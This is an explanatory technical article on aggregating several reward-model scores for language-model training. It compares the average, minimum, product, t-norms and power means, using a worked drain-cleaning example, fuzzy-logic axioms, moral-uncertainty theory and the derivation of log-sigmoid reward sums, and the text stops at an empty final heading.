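# Minimum and product aggregation of reward models: fuzzy-logic conjunction or choice under moral uncertainty

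## Combining several principles into one reward

Minimum and product aggregation are two rules for combining several scores for one piece of text into a single number. Developers of language models need such a rule because training optimizes a model for one number, while users want its answers to meet several requirements, or principles, such as being useful, honest and harmless. The minimum rule takes a response's lowest score, and the product rule multiplies all its scores together.

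Logicians use the minimum and the product to extend "and" to statements that are true only to a degree. Philosophers can also arrive at these formulas when they ask how to act while unsure which moral theory is correct. A developer might therefore use the same formula in training either to require that a response meet every principle or to hedge between rival views of what matters.

Judging responses by separate principles is common. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the practice began in 2022, when Anthropic had annotators judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) splits Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into behavioural criteria, each with its own score and weight, so that a developer can raise one weight without changing the others.

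### From comparisons to scores

Each principle has a reward model, trained to score how well a response does on that principle. Asking people for these scores directly works badly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally. Annotators therefore usually see one prompt with two responses and pick the better one.

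The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns these picks into numbers. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength $p$, always positive, and that the chance of one response beating another is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A response three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. Neural networks more naturally put out numbers of any size, negative ones included, so developers write the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the network produce the reward $r_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

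$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if the first response's reward is one point higher and 0.88 if it is two points higher, and falls to 0.12 if it is two points lower. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the algebra.

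Only differences between rewards for the same prompt are meaningful here. Adding 5 to every reward for a given prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons, so a reward of 3 could belong to a very good answer or a very bad one. The problem is worse with several reward models, because nothing makes a 3 for honesty comparable to a 3 for harmlessness.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, deal with this by choosing a reference response, which another response must beat to count as good on a principle. For harmlessness they used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness a refusal would set the bar absurdly low, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the model as it stood before reward training, and put the bar at the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards. The score on principle $i$ is then

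$$s_i = \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i(y_i^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y$ is the response and $y_i^{\text{ref}}$ the reference response for that principle. A harmlessness score of 0.40 means that, by the reward model's estimate, an annotator comparing the two for harmlessness would prefer the response to the refusal four times in ten. Wang and colleagues go on to add up the logarithms of these scores, which ranks responses exactly as multiplying the scores would.

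The choice of reference can change which response comes out best overall, because a stricter reference lowers every response's score on its principle, but some more than others.

Training then adjusts the language model to increase its average reward minus a penalty, which grows as the model's distribution of responses drifts from that of the base model it started from. The penalty preserves what the model learned in earlier stages.

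### Three responses and three winners

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with whatever is under the sink. Response A is full and accurate but barely mentions which products give off poisonous gas when mixed. B is decent and unremarkable throughout. C is the most useful, though it passes off some guesses as fact and is a little loose about safety. Give them these invented scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average | Minimum | Product |
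|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.767 | 0.40 | 0.361 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.343 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.747 | 0.60 | 0.386 |

The average picks A, the minimum picks B and the product picks C, all from the same nine numbers.

The rules differ in how much compensation they allow, that is, how far a high score on one principle can make up for a low score on another. Under the average, A's two scores of 0.95 make up for its 0.40. The minimum allows no compensation, so A would still score 0.40 even if it were perfectly helpful and perfectly honest. The product falls between the two. Halving any one score halves the total, so a very low score reduces it sharply, but C's near-perfect helpfulness is still enough to rank it above B despite lower honesty and harmlessness, and B ranks last, behind A.

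Adding raw rewards lets a high reward on one principle make up for a low one on another more than averaging scores does, because raw rewards have no ceiling. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two principles with one whose chances are 0.45 and 0.99. The two responses have the same total raw reward, although the second is more likely than not to fall short of the reference on the first principle.

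*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats principles as voters and proposes, as a bare minimum, that a response that does better on every principle should get the higher reward (economists call this Pareto optimality). This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't settle which rule is right, because the average, the minimum and the product all satisfy it. It also can't rank the responses in the drain example, where each response does worse than each of the others on at least one principle.

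Most developers who score criteria separately then add the scores up. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model mark each checklist item as met or unmet, then take a weighted average, with hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that such a sum allows dangerous trade-offs. A medical model that misses the one urgent decision can earn back the points with easy extras, such as a reminder to drink water. The paper proposes grouping the items and giving credit for a group only when every item in it is met, which amounts to multiplying 0s and 1s. The minimum and the product are identical for such binary scores and can differ only when scores between 0 and 1 are allowed.

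Other developers use the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores, which ranks responses as the product does when all of them have the same number of scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) applies it to "bottom-line" criteria such as factual consistency, because a model trained on a plain sum improved on easier rewards at their expense. *C-MORAL* (2026), on molecule design, uses it to make a candidate satisfy all constraints at once, and justifies it as a continuous approximation of the minimum. The approximation can be loose. In the drain example, the geometric mean ranks C first, at 0.728, and ranks B last, although B has the highest minimum score.

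### Choosing without knowing which moral theory is right

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires rather than about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord introduce it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all the facts about bed nets and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

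To reason about such cases, philosophers attach two quantities to each moral theory. Credence, written $c_i$, is how confident someone is that theory $i$ is the correct one; it lies between 0 and 1, and the credences in all the theories add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to one theory, or more exactly how strong the theory takes the reasons for choosing it to be. The standard rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness: multiply each theory's verdict on an option by the credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. If $t_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ according to theory $i$, the total is

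$$EC(a) = \sum_i c_i \, t_i(a)$$

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets it all, she survives with a welfare of 100 and Anne dies. If Susan splits the vial, both survive with a welfare of 49 each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, the three options (all to Anne, split, all to Charlotte) are worth 50, 49 and 0; if it counts equally, they are worth 50, 98 and 100. The expected values are 50, 73.5 and 50, so Susan should split the drug.

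She should do so even though she is certain that splitting is not the best option, since each of the two views ranks something else above it. Hedging here means accepting a small but sure moral loss to avoid risking a grave one. A person who followed only the theory she found most likely could never hedge in this way.

The calculation works because both views measure welfare in the same units, but moral views often have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone undecided between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. Under utilitarianism, killing one person to save five prevents four deaths on balance. The expected choiceworthiness of killing the one depends on whether those four deaths matter more on the utilitarian scale than breaking the prohibition does on the other theory's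 scale, and it is hard to see what would make either answer true. Some philosophers think the problem has no solution and reject the rule for that reason.

Computer scientists have nonetheless used the framework. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives an artificial agent a fixed credence in each of several ethical theories and has it act on a compromise between them. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use a credence to represent the share of a population that favours a theory, which is not quite a degree of confidence.

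### Two readings of the same formula

On the joint-satisfaction reading, the combined reward measures how far a response meets all the principles. The answer about the drain certainly has to be helpful, honest and harmless, so A's score of 0.40 is a definite defect.

On the uncertainty reading, combining principles means choosing while unsure which moral theory is correct. The three columns then hold scores from three rival theories, at most one of which is right, and A's 0.40 matters only if the theory behind the harmlessness column is the right one. MacAskill and colleagues allow the theories in their framework to be partial, or to be single moral considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. So a principle like honesty, though hardly a moral theory, can stand in for one provided someone really is unsure whether it counts.

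The choice between the readings affects when each rule is justified. Defending the minimum as a measure of joint satisfaction requires showing that good performance on one principle cannot make up for bad performance on another. Defending it as a hedge is harder than it first appears, because the standard rule for moral uncertainty is an average. With equal credences, and the scores taken as choiceworthiness on a common scale, that rule picks A. A defender of B must explain why a guaranteed 0.70 is better than a two-thirds chance of 0.95 and a one-third chance of 0.40. Strong risk aversion would justify that preference. Having no credences to average with might also justify it, since MacAskill and colleagues mention the view that a person with no idea how likely the various outcomes are should pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The product needs a separate defence on either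 reading.

The meaning of the weights changes too. If helpfulness and honesty equally split the weight not given to harmlessness, the weighted average favours A until harmlessness has about 38% of the total, then C until about 66%, and then B. Choosing 35% or 40% therefore changes which answer the user gets. If the weight represents importance, as it does for Gunjal and colleagues, the developer can set it by judging how much harm matters relative to the other principles in this use of the model. If it represents credence, the relevant evidence is the arguments for and against the moral theories. The size of the possible harm should not affect the credence, because the choiceworthiness numbers already account for it. Dividing importance weights by their total makes them add up to 1, as credences do, but does not turn them into credences. A developer who marks good style as optional is sure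 that style counts, but thinks it counts for little.

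## Minimum and product as versions of "and" for scores between 0 and 1

In ordinary logic, "this answer is honest and harmless" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. That rule doesn't cover response A, which scores 0.95 for honesty and 0.40 for harmlessness. The joint-satisfaction reading needs an "and" that works for every number between 0 and 1. Logicians have a class of candidates called triangular norms, or t-norms.

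The name "triangular norm" comes from the triangle inequality, which Karl Menger wanted in 1942 for spaces where the distance between two points is a probability distribution rather than a number. Berthold Schweizer and Abe Sklar later settled the axioms in use today. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh founded the theory of fuzzy sets, to which things can belong partly. He proposed the minimum for the overlap of two fuzzy sets and mentioned the product as another candidate. *Triangular norms. Position paper I* (Klement, Mesiar and Pap, 2004) recounts this history and collects the main results.

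### Four axioms

A t-norm is a function $T$ that takes two scores between 0 and 1 and returns one. It must meet four conditions for all scores $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- It is commutative: $T(x,y) = T(y,x)$. The order of the principles makes no difference.
- It is associative: $T(x,T(y,z)) = T(T(x,y),z)$. The grouping makes no difference either.
- It is monotone: if $y \le z$, then $T(x,y) \le T(x,z)$. Doing better on one principle never lowers the total.
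- It has 1 as its neutral element: $T(x,1) = x$. A fully met principle leaves the total where the other principles put it.

Associativity lets a rule for two scores handle any number of them, since one can combine two and then combine the result with the next. Commutativity rules out weights, so a developer who wants honesty to count for more has to change the scores before combining them, for instance by squaring the honesty score.

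The axioms together imply that a 0 on any principle makes the total 0. Because 1 is the neutral element, $T(0,1) = 0$. Replacing the 1 with a lower score $x$ cannot raise the result, because $T$ is monotone, so $T(0,x) = 0$ as well. Every t-norm therefore matches the truth table of ordinary "and" when all scores are 0 or 1. Averaging breaks this match because it gives 0.5 when one principle is fully met and another is not met at all.

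### Three t-norms and the blocked drain

Three t-norms matter most:

$$T_{\min}(x,y) = \min(x,y) \qquad T_{\text{prod}}(x,y) = xy \qquad T_{\text{Łuk}}(x,y) = \max(x+y-1,\;0)$$

The minimum also goes by the name of the logician Kurt Gödel, and the last rule by that of Jan Łukasiewicz. The Łukasiewicz t-norm is easiest to understand through shortfalls. A score of 0.95 falls short of 1 by 0.05. The rule adds up the shortfalls on all the principles, subtracts the sum from 1, and stops at 0 if the result would be negative. For $n$ scores, that comes to $\max\big(\sum_i s_i - (n-1),\,0\big)$. The drain example then gives:

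| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.361 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.343 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.386 | 0.24 |

The Łukasiewicz rule ranks A first, then C, then B, the same order as the plain sum, because it subtracts 2 from each response's sum. So a rule can meet all four axioms for "and" and still let A's excellent helpfulness and honesty make up, point for point, for its poor harmlessness.

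Only the floor at 0 separates Łukasiewicz from the sum, and it matters a good deal when there are many principles. A response that scores 0.9 on each of ten principles has shortfalls adding up to 1, so its Łukasiewicz total is 0, while its product is 0.349 and its minimum is 0.9. Every response with a larger total shortfall also gets 0, so training can no longer use the reward to distinguish between these responses.

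There are infinitely many other t-norms. The smallest, the drastic product, gives 0 whenever two or more scores are below 1, so it would give all three drain responses 0. Klement and colleagues report that the minimum, the product and Łukasiewicz are enough to build every continuous t-norm (one whose total never jumps when a score changes slightly), by stretching the scale and using different rules on different parts of it.

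The minimum is the largest t-norm. Since $y \le 1$, monotonicity gives $T(x,y) \le T(x,1) = x$, and by the same argument $T(x,y) \le y$, so no t-norm can exceed the lower of its two inputs. A response with a total of 0.6 under any t-norm therefore scored at least 0.6 on every principle.

The minimum is also the only idempotent t-norm, meaning the only one that returns $x$ when every input is $x$. If a t-norm has $T(x,x) = x$ for every $x$, then for any two scores $x \le y$, $T(x,y) \ge T(x,x) = x$, because raising an input cannot lower the total. The previous argument showed that the total cannot exceed $x$ either, so it equals $x$, the minimum. Under the other two rules, repeating a score strictly between 0 and 1 gives a total below that score. Response B's three scores of 0.7 have a product of 0.343 and a Łukasiewicz total of 0.10, and a fourth 0.7 would lower these to 0.240 and 0.

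The rules also reward different improvements. Suppose training can raise one of A's scores by 0.01. Under the minimum, raising harmlessness adds 0.01 to the total and raising honesty adds nothing. Under the product, the gains are 0.0090 for harmlessness and 0.0038 for honesty. Under Łukasiewicz, both are 0.01. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the effect on neural networks trained directly through such formulas. With the minimum, the training signal reaches only the lowest score. With the product, the signal fades when any score gets close to 0, though taking logarithms partly fixes this. With Łukasiewicz, the signal reaches every score as long as the total stays above 0.

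### Conjunction as addition on another scale

The product and Łukasiewicz t-norms are both sums in disguise. Choose a function $t$ that turns a score into a penalty, with no penalty for a perfect score, so $t(1) = 0$, and larger penalties for lower scores. Add the penalties, then convert the total back into a score:

$$T(x,y) = t^{-1}\big(\min(t(x)+t(y),\; t(0))\big)$$

The sum is capped at $t(0)$ because no penalty can be worse than that of a score of 0. Mathematicians call $t$ an additive generator. *Triangular norms. Position paper II* (Klement, Mesiar and Pap, 2004) gives the standard cases, in which $t(x) = 1 - x$ yields Łukasiewicz and $t(x) = -\ln x$ yields the product. With $-\ln x$, a score of 0 has an infinite penalty, so the cap never applies.

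| Response | Sum of shortfalls, $1-s_i$ | Sum of $-\ln s_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.92 = 1.02 |
| B | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.90 | 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.07 |
| C | 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.76 | 0.01 + 0.51 + 0.43 = 0.95 |

The two penalties are almost the same for scores near 1 but differ more as scores fall. A score of 0.40 gets a penalty of 0.60 on one scale and 0.92 on the other, and a score of 0.01 gets 0.99 and 4.61. The extra penalty for A's harmlessness is enough to put C ahead.

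Whether a developer "sums the rewards" or "requires all the principles" therefore depends partly on the scale of the rewards. Wang and colleagues add up log-sigmoid rewards, which amounts to applying the product t-norm to the scores. Adding the scores themselves amounts to using the Łukasiewicz t-norm without its floor at 0.

A sum of rewards is not always a conjunction, though. Suppose a developer adds up raw rewards, each measured from its reference response, and applies the sigmoid to the total. Two scores of 0.9 then combine to 0.988, which is higher than either of them, and no t-norm allows this. The score that leaves the others unchanged is 0.5, the score of a response level with the reference, whereas for a t-norm it is 1. Klement and colleagues mention operations of this sort, called uninorms, whose neutral element lies strictly between 0 and 1. Good scores reinforce each other under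 such a rule, so it works more like adding up evidence than like "and".

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how the scale on which scores are added affects ranking. They had a language model, Mistral-7B, judge candidate answers one criterion at a time, added up the judgments, and counted how often the totals put a whole group of candidates in the right order. On one dataset, adding the judge's log-odds that each criterion was met ranked 75.3% of the groups correctly. Converting the log-odds to probabilities with the smoothly increasing sigmoid function before adding gave 74.6%, and converting them to a plain yes or no gave 31.4%. Much of that last drop probably comes from ties, which are common among yes-or-no totals and were counted as errors. The experiment doesn't show which scale makes the best "and", because it defined the right order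 by the number of criteria met, which is already a sum.

The minimum has no additive generator. Klement and colleagues cite the stronger result that no continuous functions $f$, $g$ and $h$ make $\min(x,y)$ equal to $f(g(x)+h(y))$. The minimum lacks a generator because it is idempotent, meaning that $\min(x,x)=x$. With a generator, combining a score with itself would double its penalty, and the doubled penalty could not convert back to the same score unless the original penalty was zero or already at the cap.

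Sums can nevertheless come as close to the minimum as one likes. If we raise each penalty to a power $\lambda$, add the results, and take the $\lambda$-th root, the largest penalty dominates as $\lambda$ grows. Starting from shortfalls, this gives the Yager family of t-norms. In the drain example, $\lambda = 1$ picks A, the plain sum's winner, and $\lambda = 1.5$ picks C with a total of 0.403. Squaring the shortfalls before adding them ($\lambda = 2$) is enough to pick the minimum's winner, B, with 0.480.

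### Fuzzy goals and constraints

Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, turned these operators into a theory of choice. They observed that real goals and constraints often have no sharp boundary. Their examples are a constraint that the cost of something should not be "substantially higher" than a given amount, and a goal that a quantity should be near a target. If the amount is £100, a cost of £105 might meet the constraint to degree 0.9 and a cost of £150 only to degree 0.2.

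Each goal and each constraint is thus a fuzzy set of alternatives, and a decision is their intersection: the alternatives that meet this goal and that constraint. The usual way to compute the intersection is the minimum. With $\mu_G(a)$ for the degree to which alternative $a$ meets the goal and $\mu_C(a)$ for the constraint,

$$\mu_D(a) = \min\big(\mu_G(a),\, \mu_C(a)\big)$$

The best choice is the alternative with the highest $\mu_D$. If the alternatives are the three answers about the drain and the degrees are their scores, the best choice is B.

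Goals and constraints enter this formula in the same way. Helpfulness, which people tend to see as a goal to maximize, and harmlessness, which they tend to see as a limit to respect, are both expressed as degrees between 0 and 1, and the lowest degree is the overall score.

Bellman and Zadeh's formula is a nearly pure example of the joint-satisfaction reading. It takes as given which goals and constraints apply and how far each alternative meets them, and it includes no credences or rival theories. Bellman and Zadeh did allow for uncertainty about what will happen, since some of the systems they discuss behave randomly, but not for uncertainty about whether a goal is worth having.

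If a developer adds a fourth principle from a moral theory in which they have a credence of only 0.02, a low score on that principle reduces the minimum as much as an equally low score on honesty would. The developer could weaken the principle's influence by raising all its scores towards 1, but those scores would then no longer measure how far a response meets it.

### An "and" made from averages

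Some engineers have built a conjunction that is not a t-norm at all. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, start from "fulfillment", a number from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success) for each objective of a robot. Their logic combines these numbers with a power mean:

$$m_p(s_1,\dots,s_n) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

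The ordinary average is the case $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula tends to the geometric mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it tends to the minimum. El Mabsout and colleagues count the formula as "and" when $p$ is 0 or below, with a lower $p$ making a stricter "and". They define "or" by subtracting each score from 1, combining the results with "and", and subtracting the combined score from 1. Another operator raises an objective's score by an offset, so that the robot works on the other objectives first.

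In the drain example, the harmonic mean ($p = -1$) picks C, as the geometric mean does, with 0.712 against B's 0.700. At $p = -2$, B wins by 0.700 to 0.698, so a stricter value of $p$ can change the result. El Mabsout and colleagues used only $p = 0$ and $p = -1$ in their experiments and found that the choice mainly affected the speed of learning.

Like a t-norm, this "and" gives 0 when any objective scores 0, which proved useful in an experiment where a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop forward. The standard reward for this task is a sum, and robots trained without the new logic often collected about 1,000 points by standing still. The conjunction gave such behaviour a fulfillment of 0.000038, because the formula required every part of the leg to move forward. After 48,000 training steps, over ten runs, robots trained with the logic averaged 2,289 points on the standard reward, against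 750 for those trained without it. This is good evidence for conjunction over addition in this task, but not for power means over t-norms, since a product or a minimum would also have given a motionless robot a score near 0.

Power means break two of the t-norm axioms. First, 1 is no longer neutral. The geometric mean of 0.49 and 1 is 0.70, so a perfect score on a second objective raises the total above the score on the first. Second, power means are not associative. If we combine A's scores two at a time with the geometric mean, starting with helpfulness and honesty and then including harmlessness, we get 0.616. Starting with honesty and harmlessness and then including helpfulness gives 0.765. The last score included gets half the total weight. Applying the mean to all the scores at once avoids this and gives 0.712, but a developer who adds a principle later needs the original scores.

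By a common definition this is not a conjunction. *Multivariate integration of functions depending explicitly on the minimum and the maximum* (2007) calls a function conjunctive only if it never exceeds its lowest input, and A's geometric mean of 0.712 is far above its lowest score of 0.40. El Mabsout and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee instead. If $n$ scores have a power mean of $y$, each of them is at least

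$$\big(n(y^p - 1) + 1\big)^{1/p}$$

With two objectives, $p = -2$ and a mean of 0.9, neither score can be below 0.825. (The paper gives 0.38 for this case, but its formula gives 0.825.) With ten objectives, the lower bound is 0.547.

Economists also use these power means to combine the welfare of different people. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the interests of stakeholders. The minimum is then the egalitarian rule, the geometric mean the Nash rule and the average the utilitarian rule. One can't tell from the formula alone whether its inputs are principles, people or theories.

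### Should "x and x" equal x squared?

El Mabsout and colleagues defend their departure from fuzzy logic by objecting that combining a score $x$ with itself gives $x^2$ in fuzzy logic, whereas their power means return $x$. If $x$ measures how fulfilled an objective is, stating the objective twice should not make it less fulfilled.

This objection applies to the product and Łukasiewicz t-norms but not to fuzzy logic as a whole, because the minimum is also a t-norm and returns $x$ when $x$ is combined with itself. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) gives this as the advantage of Gödel's logic, in which truth values do not degrade as more statements are joined. El Mabsout and colleagues themselves note that their operator becomes the minimum t-norm in the limit.

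The objection to the product is right when the same principle is stated twice, but doubtful when two different principles have the same score. "Honest and honest" means the same as "honest", so a score of 0.7 should stay at 0.7. But the formula takes only numbers as inputs, so a rule that returns 0.7 for a repeated principle must also return 0.7 for two different principles that each score 0.7, where the intuition is much weaker. One can reasonably hold that an answer that is somewhat dishonest and somewhat dangerous is further from meeting both principles than an answer that is only somewhat dishonest is from meeting the honesty principle. If the scores are probabilities, $x^2$ may even be the correct figure for two different principles that each score $x$.

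The disagreement also affects less than it seems to. For a fixed number of principles, a power mean and a t-norm can rank responses identically. Put the definition of the power mean into the formula for El Mabsout and colleagues' guarantee, and it becomes

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} - (n-1)\Big)^{1/p}$$

This is a t-norm from the Schweizer–Sklar family (for positive $p$ it needs a floor at 0). It equals the Łukasiewicz t-norm at $p = 1$, tends to the product as $p$ approaches 0, and tends to the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Except on the floor, it rises whenever the power mean rises, so the two rank any set of responses in the same order. The difference between $x$ and $x^2$ therefore doesn't affect which of several answers to one prompt is picked as best.

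The choice between the product and the geometric mean can matter in training, because training maximizes an average over many responses. Suppose two models are scored on two principles. One always scores 0.7 on both, while the other scores 0.95 on both half the time and 0.3 on both the other half. The erratic model has a slightly higher average product, at 0.496 against 0.490, but the steady model has a clearly higher average geometric mean, at 0.700 against 0.625. A developer who wants consistent answers therefore has a reason to prefer the geometric mean, though that reason concerns risk rather than the meaning of "and".

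Power means also don't fully solve the problem of repetition that motivates the objection. If a developer lists harmlessness twice by mistake, A's four scores are 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40, and their geometric mean is 0.616 instead of 0.712 because it counts harmlessness twice. Combining the two copies first would restore the original total, but only if someone notices the duplication and counts the pair as one entry. The minimum stays at 0.40 whether or not anyone notices.

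## Why a sum of log-sigmoid rewards is the log-probability of meeting every principle

Multiplying scores can also be justified without fuzzy logic. If each score is the probability that a response meets a principle, and the judgments are independent, then the product is the probability that the response meets all the principles. Wang and colleagues arrive at the product this way. They state what training should achieve and derive the reward that achieves it, which is a sum of log-sigmoid rewards, the log of this product.

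### Training as filtering

A developer could run the base model many times, have a judge mark each response as good or bad, and delete the bad ones. Responses that the base model writes often would still be common among those left, but less so if the judge tended to mark them as bad.

Wang and colleagues take this filtered distribution as the goal of training. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and let $G$ be a variable that equals 1 if the response is good and 0 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the filtered distribution is

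$$P(y \mid x, G=1) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, P(G=1 \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the base model gives the three answers about the drain equally often, and each answer's product (0.361 for A, 0.343 for B and 0.386 for C) is its probability of being good. After filtering, A makes up about 33% of the answers, B 31% and C 35%, which is close to the original third each. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the filter's strength with a setting $\gamma$, raising $P(G=1 \mid x,y)$ to the power $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the power is 20, and C makes up 74% of the answers, A 19% and B 7%.

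A power of 20 is like keeping a response only if 20 independent judgments all favour it. Wang and colleagues' listed settings for training on two principles correspond to powers between about 9 and 70, so their training filtered responses far more strictly than a single judgment would. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls this kind of reweighting a "generalized Bayes update", with a "pseudo-likelihood" in place of an ordinary probability.

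### The reward that reaches this goal

Let $u$ be the reward and $\pi$ the model in training. For each prompt, training maximizes the average reward minus the drift penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[u(x,y)\big] - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximizing this quantity brings the model as close as possible to the distribution

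$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(u(x,y)/\gamma\big)$$

The filtered distribution multiplies $\pi_0$ by $P(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$, and this one multiplies it by $(e^{u})^{1/\gamma}$. The two are the same if $e^u$ equals the probability that the response is good, so the right reward is

$$u(x,y) = \log P(G=1 \mid x,y)$$

Wang and colleagues count a response as good if it beats the reference response, so its score is the probability that it does. The right reward is the logarithm of that probability, which is the log-sigmoid reward.

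The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, and log-sigmoid rewards satisfy this. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explicitly assumes negative rewards so that $e^r$ can be the probability of a yes-or-no event. Raw rewards, however, can be positive. The exponential of a raw reward, measured relative to the reference response, is the odds of beating the reference, $p/(1-p)$, which can be any positive number. Training therefore multiplies the base model's probabilities by odds when the rewards are raw and by probabilities when they are log-sigmoid.

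Odds and probabilities differ most for responses that are already very good. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. At $\gamma = 1$, training on raw rewards multiplies the base model's ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about ten, while training on log-sigmoid rewards multiplies it by only 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably.

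### From one principle to several

With several principles, let $G_i$ equal 1 if the response beats the reference response for principle $i$. The goal is now to keep only responses for which every $G_i$ is 1, and the same argument gives the reward

$$u(x,y) = \log P(G_1 = 1, \dots, G_n = 1 \mid x, y)$$

Separate reward models do not provide this probability, because each one covers a single principle. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment on each principle is independent of the judgments on all the others. The joint probability is then the product of the scores, and its logarithm is a sum:

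$$u(x,y) = \log \prod_{i=1}^n s_i = \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i(y_i^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The independence assumption applies to repeated judgments of one response. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses, for example if refusals tend to be harmless and unhelpful. If the assumption fails, the individual scores determine only a range for the joint probability.

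*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used the same step earlier to steer GPT-2 as it completed couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. Each new line had to keep the metre, rhyme and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained one predictor for each requirement, assumed that the requirements were conditionally independent, and added the three log-probabilities to GPT-2's own at each token. In an automatic check, 44% of the lines met all three requirements, compared with 21% from a fine-tuned model, none from GPT-2 alone and 45% of Shakespeare's own lines.

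The sum of log-sigmoid rewards is the logarithm of the joint probability, though the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper loosely equates it with the probability itself. Response C's sum is −0.95, the logarithm of 0.386. The same answer to a prompt scores highest on either measure, but the difference can matter in training, which averages the reward over many responses. The erratic model described earlier, which scores 0.95 on both principles half the time and 0.3 on both the other half, has a slightly higher average product than the model that always scores 0.7. Its average log-probability is much lower, at −1.26 against −0.71, so training on the sum favours the steady model. The logarithm has no lower limit, so one response that almost certainly fails can cancel the gains from many good ones.

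The log-sigmoid sum also gives different scores to Wang and colleagues' two responses, which have equal total raw rewards. One response is balanced, with a 0.9 probability of meeting each principle, and the other is lopsided, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99.

| Response | Sum of raw rewards | Sum of log-sigmoid rewards | Probability of meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.105 − 0.105 = −0.211 | 0.810 |
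| Lopsided | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | −0.799 − 0.010 = −0.809 | 0.446 |

The raw sums are equal because the odds multiply to 81 for both responses ($9 \times 9$ and $0.818 \times 99$). Under the log-sigmoid sum, training at $\gamma = 1$ favours the balanced response by 0.810 to 0.446, or about 1.8 to 1, on top of any difference in the responses' probabilities under the base model. A stronger filter widens this gap, to more than 200 to 1 at a power of 9, but the raw sums stay tied.

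### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

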